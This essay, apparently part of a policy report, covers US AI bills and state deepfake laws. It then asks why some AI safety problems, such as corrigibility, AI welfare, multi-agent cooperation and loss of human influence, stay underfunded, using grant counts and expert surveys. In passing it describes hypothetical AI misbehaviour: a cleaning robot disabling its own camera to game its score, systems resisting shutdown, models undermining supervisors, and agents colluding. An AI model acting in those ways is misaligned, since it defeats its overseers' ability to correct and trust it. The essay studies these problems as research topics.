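Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills, MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before any release. FRONTIER is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford preferred SAFE, which would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when a model harms outsiders by doing something unintended, and let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of SAFE's provisions would take 18 months to start.

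The clearest difference from the summer is that none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues called "remarkable". The June draft would have overridden state laws on frontier developers for three years, which led Bullock to judge it harmful on balance even though he thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed. The July bill would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. I doubt that September's headlines were the only cause of the change. By December, the midterm elections had taken place, the Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and Obernolte was no longer formally on the bill.

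### Why deepfake laws pass

Media coverage helps explain why there are so many deepfake laws, since legislators who had heard about the fake Biden call had a reason to act before the next election. But it doesn't explain which laws passed. Election deepfakes got enormous attention in 2023 and 2024, and Congress passed nothing on them. AI fraud was constantly in the news, but few new laws anywhere addressed it. Congress did pass a law on sexual images, almost unanimously.

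Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and only two members of the House voted against it. Election deepfakes mostly harm voters in general, and the victims of catastrophic AI risk are all in the future. But most legislators learn about identifiable victims through the news, so it is hard to separate the effect of the victims from the effect of the coverage. Comparing state legislatures could help, because they all get the same national news but only some have a local case. If, for example, 60 percent of states with a local victim passed a law within a year and 35 percent of states without one did, national coverage could not explain the 25-point difference. Researchers would have to count cases from police or school records, because a count from newspapers would miss cases that got no coverage.

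Existing law explains the pattern across types of risk well. Nearly every state already punished people for sharing real intimate images without consent, and Virginia extended its law to fake ones in 2019 by adding a few words. Existing fraud laws already covered deepfake fraud, so prosecutors hardly needed a new statute. The coverage explanation would fit this case poorly, because it predicts many fraud laws. SB 53's drafters, by contrast, had to define a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident from scratch. One could test the role of existing law by comparing states that only had to amend a statute with states that had to write one, during the same months of news. If coverage is what matters, both groups should act at about the same time.

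The effect of cost to industry is easiest to study when measures address the same risk but impose different costs. SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits, failed. A year later, SB 53 passed with milder requirements, mostly to publish documents and report incidents. The White House's retreat from 90 days of review to 30 looks similar. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does impose costs on platforms by requiring them to remove images, but they already had systems for doing so, and Meta, Google and TikTok supported it. Increased media coverage could also have helped SB 53 pass, so a proper test would need many pairs of strict and mild bills that legislatures considered in the same session.

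The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from the effect of cost, because companies lobby hardest against laws that would be expensive for them. Opponents of election deepfake laws, such as Kohls and Elon Musk's company X, mostly fought them in court after they had passed. Lobbying records can help, since they show what companies spent on each bill, though not what they asked for in private.

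Congress may soon provide a better test of whether public attention determines which AI risks become law. Coverage of AI risk is high and, as Schiff noted, the biggest companies are now asking for regulation. If public attention drives the outcome, the strict provisions of the three bills (licensing and liability) should survive along with the mild ones (audits and incident reports). If only the mild ones pass, cost and lobbying will have mattered more.

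## Which safety problems stay neglected, and whether framing explains it

A kill switch law can require developers to remain able to stop their models, but somebody still has to work out how to build a model that lets people stop it. Whether anyone does depends partly on what researchers choose to study. Premise 4 of the neglect argument is that researchers, like funders and governments, follow public attention. Premise 5 is that the neglected problems deserve more funding and attention than they get.

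### When a small budget is a problem

Neglectedness depends on what more money or work would achieve, so the test is the effect of the next dollar:

harm prevented by the next dollar = expected harm × share of that harm the dollar would prevent

One safety problem is more neglected than another if moving a dollar from the second to the first would prevent more harm overall.

| Problem | Current budget | Expected harm | Share prevented by the next $1m | Harm prevented |
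|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| B | $100m | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| C | $1m | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Problem B is more neglected than problem A, even though B's budget is a hundred times larger. Problems A and C have the same budget and cause the same harm, but only C is badly neglected, because nobody knows how to use more money on A.

People in effective altruism often use "neglected" more loosely, to mean any problem that few people work on, and judge importance and tractability separately. In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, Dickens favoured policy advocacy over technical safety research mainly because it was "much more neglected". This shortcut is sensible when two options are otherwise similar, but it would rank A and C equally.

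The best recent evidence on expected harm comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasoning. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, then assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

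| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The fall from one column to the next is a rough guide to how much effort would help. In these estimates, precautions cut the risk from competition between developers by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues warned that larger risks have more room to fall, and that experts may have imagined different precautions. The figures also describe the effect of a whole programme of work, which can be large even if one more grant would add little.

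The panel's ratings give only mixed support to the view that misinformation gets too much attention. The panel gave false information an average severity score of 3.44 out of 5, the fifth highest and just below the top score of 3.49. But it estimated a 12.8 percent chance that false information would cause a catastrophe, which is lower than the chances in the table.

### From a headline to a research topic

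A slight prejudice among referees can be enough to drive researchers away from a topic. Suppose a conference accepts 25 percent of papers on ordinary topics but 20 percent of equally good papers on loss of control, because a few referees associate the subject with films. A doctoral student who submits four papers has a 26 percent chance of getting at least two accepted on an ordinary topic, but an 18 percent chance on loss of control. If a hiring committee counts papers, that difference becomes a serious disadvantage, and supervisors who notice this steer their next students to other topics. Loss of control then produces fewer results, which makes it look even more speculative to the next referee.

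Researchers can avoid some of this by relabelling their work. A study of whether a system resists shutdown might be described as a study of reliability. Funders relabel too, as the British and American safety institutes did in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has renamed its "AI Safety Science" work "Science of Trustworthy AI", according to Manifund.

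*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), a much-cited paper, may be an early example of framing shaping which safety problems get attention. It noted that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly chosen objectives. It said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to have a productive discussion, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. It focused instead on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

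"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an office cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or switch off its own camera so that it never sees any mess. It might throw away something valuable because its owners can't check every decision, experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or apply habits from the office in a factory where they are dangerous. Each mistake illustrated one of five research problems that the paper presented as ready for experiments.

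"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can be read as relabelling, because a robot that blinds itself to get a good score has the same basic fault as a superintelligence that games its objective. But the paper doesn't hide the connection, since its first page mentions concerns about the long-term effects of powerful AI and it predicts that its five problems will become more important as AI improves. There was also a scientific reason for the change of subject, because researchers in 2016 could run experiments on simple learning agents but not on a superintelligence. The text doesn't show whether it would have been written differently if nobody had ridiculed the extreme scenarios.

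Writing this way probably did help reach other researchers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a small pilot study in which 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical texts written for researchers like them over more philosophical ones.

The 2016 wording also had a drawback. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the technical process had gone wrong, which in Entman's terms is a choice of cause. A reader then looks for a faulty objective or unsuitable training data and may overlook a company that released its product too early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects of each that such technical categories do not adequately address. The original paper mentioned corrigibility, or whether a system accepts correction, only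 in a parenthesis in its discussion of side effects, where it called shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right".

### Little evidence of fear

There is little direct evidence that researchers have avoided topics for fear of ridicule. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) suggests that sensational coverage has probably given many of them "Terminator-aversion", and mentions a worry that talk of risk could lead the whole field to lose its funding. Both are plausible, but the first is the author's impression and the second is other people's argument. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted a "paucity of technical-level writing" on existential risk from AI. Stigma could explain that shortage, but so could disbelief in the risk or not knowing where to start.

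Surveys and interviews mostly cover what researchers believe rather than which problems they have avoided. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about how they saw the risks from current and future systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many of the experts were unfamiliar with specific ideas in AI safety. This suggests that researchers may neglect some problems because they haven't heard of them, which is a simpler explanation than stigma.

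Other researchers know about existential risk but worry more about other problems. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered an open question about what worried them most. Existential risk was not their main worry. If they are sincere, they work on other problems because they think those matter more.

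People who dislike a frame may also refuse to answer questions that use it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take a survey on AI's future, but declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. Half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more. That figure would be too high if many other sceptics also declined.

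Researchers could test for stigma more directly by sending referees the same paper with an introduction about either a cleaning robot or human extinction, then comparing the scores.

### Papers and grants out of step

Without such an experiment, we can at least check whether research grows in the areas that receive grants or headlines. A dataset published in 2026 traces the history of AI safety through 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, including grants, papers and new organisations. Its author also counted the preprints that matched search terms for 23 areas of research.

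Papers on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a model, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Yet the dataset contains only about $1 million of itemised grants for interpretability. The author measured the mismatch like this:

mismatch = number of papers ÷ (grants to the area × average papers per grant dollar across all areas)

A result of 1 would mean that an area produced as many papers as its grants would predict. Interpretability scored about 37, probably because grants don't pay for most of the work. AI companies employ their own interpretability researchers, and the dataset leaves out their salaries. Interpretability's growth was also roughly in line with the field's. Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability papers increased about 9.5 times, while papers on AI safety as a whole increased nearly 11 times, from 351 to 3,813.

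Grants for AI governance grew faster than papers on it, rising 46-fold from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. They had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, so most of the growth came before the surge of public interest that followed ChatGPT's release on 30 November of that year. The author nonetheless presents the increase as an explosion after ChatGPT.

The series also seems to omit the largest grant of the period. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Spreading it evenly would add $11 million a year to the series, and governance grants would then have grown about 2.4 times between 2020 and 2023 instead of 12 times.

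The dataset has other serious gaps. One person compiled it and warns that the number of events partly reflects how thoroughly they searched each period. Its itemised grants for 2024 to 2026 total about $335 million, less than the $409 million that Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

Relabelling also makes the paper counts harder to interpret. The number of papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The author traces the method to *Concrete Problems*, but it is now a standard way to make commercial chatbots more useful. Some of those papers are safety research, but many are ordinary product development.

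### Six problems compared

If public attention drove research and funding, problems prominent in the news should receive more of both than obscure ones. The news ratings in this table are rough judgements, because Allaham and colleagues published counts only for seven broad categories of risk. The last column uses *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual list of about 800 papers, posts and other links.

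| Problem | Visibility in the news | Money that outsiders can trace | Outputs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detection | High | Mostly outside AI safety grant lists | Outside the review's scope |
| Interpretability | Low | About $1m in itemised grants, $50m invested in one start-up | 77 on its two largest topics |
| Corrigibility | Low by name, higher as "kill switches" | $207,000 from a specialised fund in 2026 | 9 |
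| Cooperation among AI systems | Low | Up to $10m in one joint call in 2026 | 24 |
| AI welfare | Low | No clear total | Outside the review's scope |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Low by name, high as job losses | No clear total | 13 in a broader category |

The output counts are approximate. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader from the research company AE Studio pointed out that three entries about its work had correct links but apparently invented titles. The reviewers also admitted that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people already know how to write a paper about.

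Deepfake detection has publicity and practical advantages. Researchers can score a detector on a mix of real and fake videos, and banks that lose money to fraudsters have a reason to buy a good one. Despite the publicity, the US government dropped work on tracing synthetic content from its research agreements in 2025. Detection for victims who can't pay may still be underfunded.

Interpretability gets far less press but has still flourished. It produces publishable results, and companies have commercial reasons to understand their models. The start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors for this work.

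Interpretability also fits the way official documents describe AI risk. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used an AI model to sort more than 950 governance documents by the risks they covered, and lack of transparency or interpretability was among the most common. A regulator who wants to know why a bank's software refused a loan and a researcher who suspects a model of deception can both support interpretability research. Framing may therefore have helped the field, more through policy documents than through newspapers.

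### Corrigibility on $132,000

Stigma should hurt corrigibility more than any other safety problem, because a machine that fights back when people try to switch it off resembles the plot of a *Terminator* film. Corrigibility receives little dedicated money. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports that the fund received more than 100 applications totaling about $2.5 million and awarded $132,000 to eight applicants. The largest grant was $35,000, for a benchmark and an attempt to train a model to be corrigible. The smallest was $1,500, for a physician to study cases in which an AI system overrides a person's decision for that person's own good.

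The fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes by November, bringing its total to $207,000, or about 0.02% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes an earlier contest that offered prizes of up to $100,000 for work on corrigibility and a related problem, though its organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

Some relevant work goes by other names. The 2025 review lists 22 outputs on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from a model that may be trying to undermine its supervisors. Corrigibility research instead tries to build a model that won't resist them. By the reviewers' count, six research agendas addressed corrigibility and 24 addressed the difficulty of specifying human values.

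Max Harms, who manages the fund, had proposed training models with corrigibility as their only goal. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially nobody had followed this up with experiments, and that there were no benchmarks for it. The lack of benchmarks is a strong alternative to stigma as an explanation for the neglect, because a young researcher who needs publications will find it easier to improve a score on an existing test than to argue about what the test should be.

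A shortage of willing researchers is a weaker explanation for the neglect. Two of the eight grantees first contacted Harms after hearing him on a podcast, which suggests that some people had stayed away only because they didn't know about the subject. The British government's alignment fund also drew far more applications than it could support. UK AISI received more than 800, from 42 countries, and announced 60 grants in the first round.

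Experienced researchers may still be scarce. Harms thought many of the applicants he rejected deserved funding, but he also saw a good chance that some of his grantees, many of whom were new to the field, would not deliver much. The fund's small size was a constraint from the start. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* gives a budget of $50,000 to $150,000 for the round. Meeting every request would have cost a large foundation very little. I think corrigibility is probably neglected in the strict sense, because even a low chance of progress could justify another $2 million, but nobody has shown what that money would achieve.

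### A donor and digital minds

The clearest evidence of framing affecting a funder comes from AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. In 2024, Open Philanthropy said that its staff had been interested in exploring the subject but that Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, did not plan to fund it. Moskovitz explained in a public discussion that such work "primes the idea" that AI safety concerns are about machines becoming conscious, which he called "Terminator scenarios".

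He later took back part of that answer because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He said he had not meant to argue against the research and hoped another donor would support it. He gave other reasons for narrowing his giving, including limited time and a lack of conviction about some areas. By October 2025, Good Ventures was open to funding the subject again.

The film comparison seems to have influenced a budget, but not in the way the neglect argument predicts. Moskovitz kept funding work on loss of control, but he was wary of a neighbouring subject that might make that work look silly. People who want a stigmatised field to seem respectable can end up stigmatising stranger topics, and a count of grants for AI safety as a whole would not show this.

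Other obstacles would remain even if nobody had seen the films. A company that found evidence of suffering in its chatbot would face new costs and little obvious profit. AI welfare is also hard to measure. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about it but left it out of the main results because their severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems. They had told experts to adapt the scale's human rights column, and several found that too hard.

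Funders' own beliefs matter a great deal in a field as small as AI welfare. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, names AI welfare as a priority but has not said how much of its 2026 giving will go to it. Longview Philanthropy has had a private fund for digital minds, but the fund's public page no longer works.

### Problems without a villain

Cooperation among AI systems is just as obscure as AI welfare but has attracted more money. It includes how AI agents that work for different people might bargain, keep promises or collude. CSET found that risks from interactions between AI systems were among the least covered in governance documents, along with AI welfare and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. These risks are not prominent in the news either.

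The field began with a few committed funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists a $500,000 grant for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, covering 2021 to 2025. It has since given 639,830 Swedish kronor to a researcher at Uppsala University to study how to measure AI systems' ability to coerce. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a call for research on multi-agent safety, offering up to $10 million in total and up to $1 million per project.

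Commercial value can probably explain this growth, but public attention can't. Companies now sell agents that deal with other companies' agents, so they have a practical reason to study how those agents interact. Researchers can also simulate these interactions cheaply, which makes the subject easier to measure than AI welfare. No winners of the joint call had been announced by 1 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether there are enough good researchers to use the money.

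Gradual loss of human influence has fewer of these advantages. The concern is that governments, employers and cultural institutions could come to depend on AI instead of people, until people can no longer steer them. Voters and workers have some power today because states and companies need their consent and labour. They could lose that power even if every AI system followed orders.

This problem gets far less official attention than expert concern would suggest. Saeri's panel ranked power centralisation among the most severe AI risks, and 23.5 percent of the experts put it in their top three concerns. But a later version of the CSET analysis, by the MIT AI Risk Repository, found it among the risks that governance documents cover least. Power centralisation is only part of this problem, since a small group could seize power while still controlling its AI systems, but it is the closest match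 on both lists.

Ridicule is a poor explanation for the gap, because the scenario involves no robots or sudden catastrophe that people might find absurd. Journalists constantly cover one part of it, job loss, but they usually present it as a loss of income rather than a loss of political power. The German GTR AI Safety Fund lists both power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development among its subjects, but it has not published how much it will spend on either.

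The problem is also hard to turn into a research project. No benchmark can measure how much influence people have lost, and the work requires economists and political scientists as well as AI researchers. The companies best placed to study it profit when customers hand more decisions to AI. One expert on Saeri's panel doubted that technical measures alone could reverse the concentration of power. If that is right, the neglected work is more likely to be in law and politics, and a larger budget for AI laboratories would help little.
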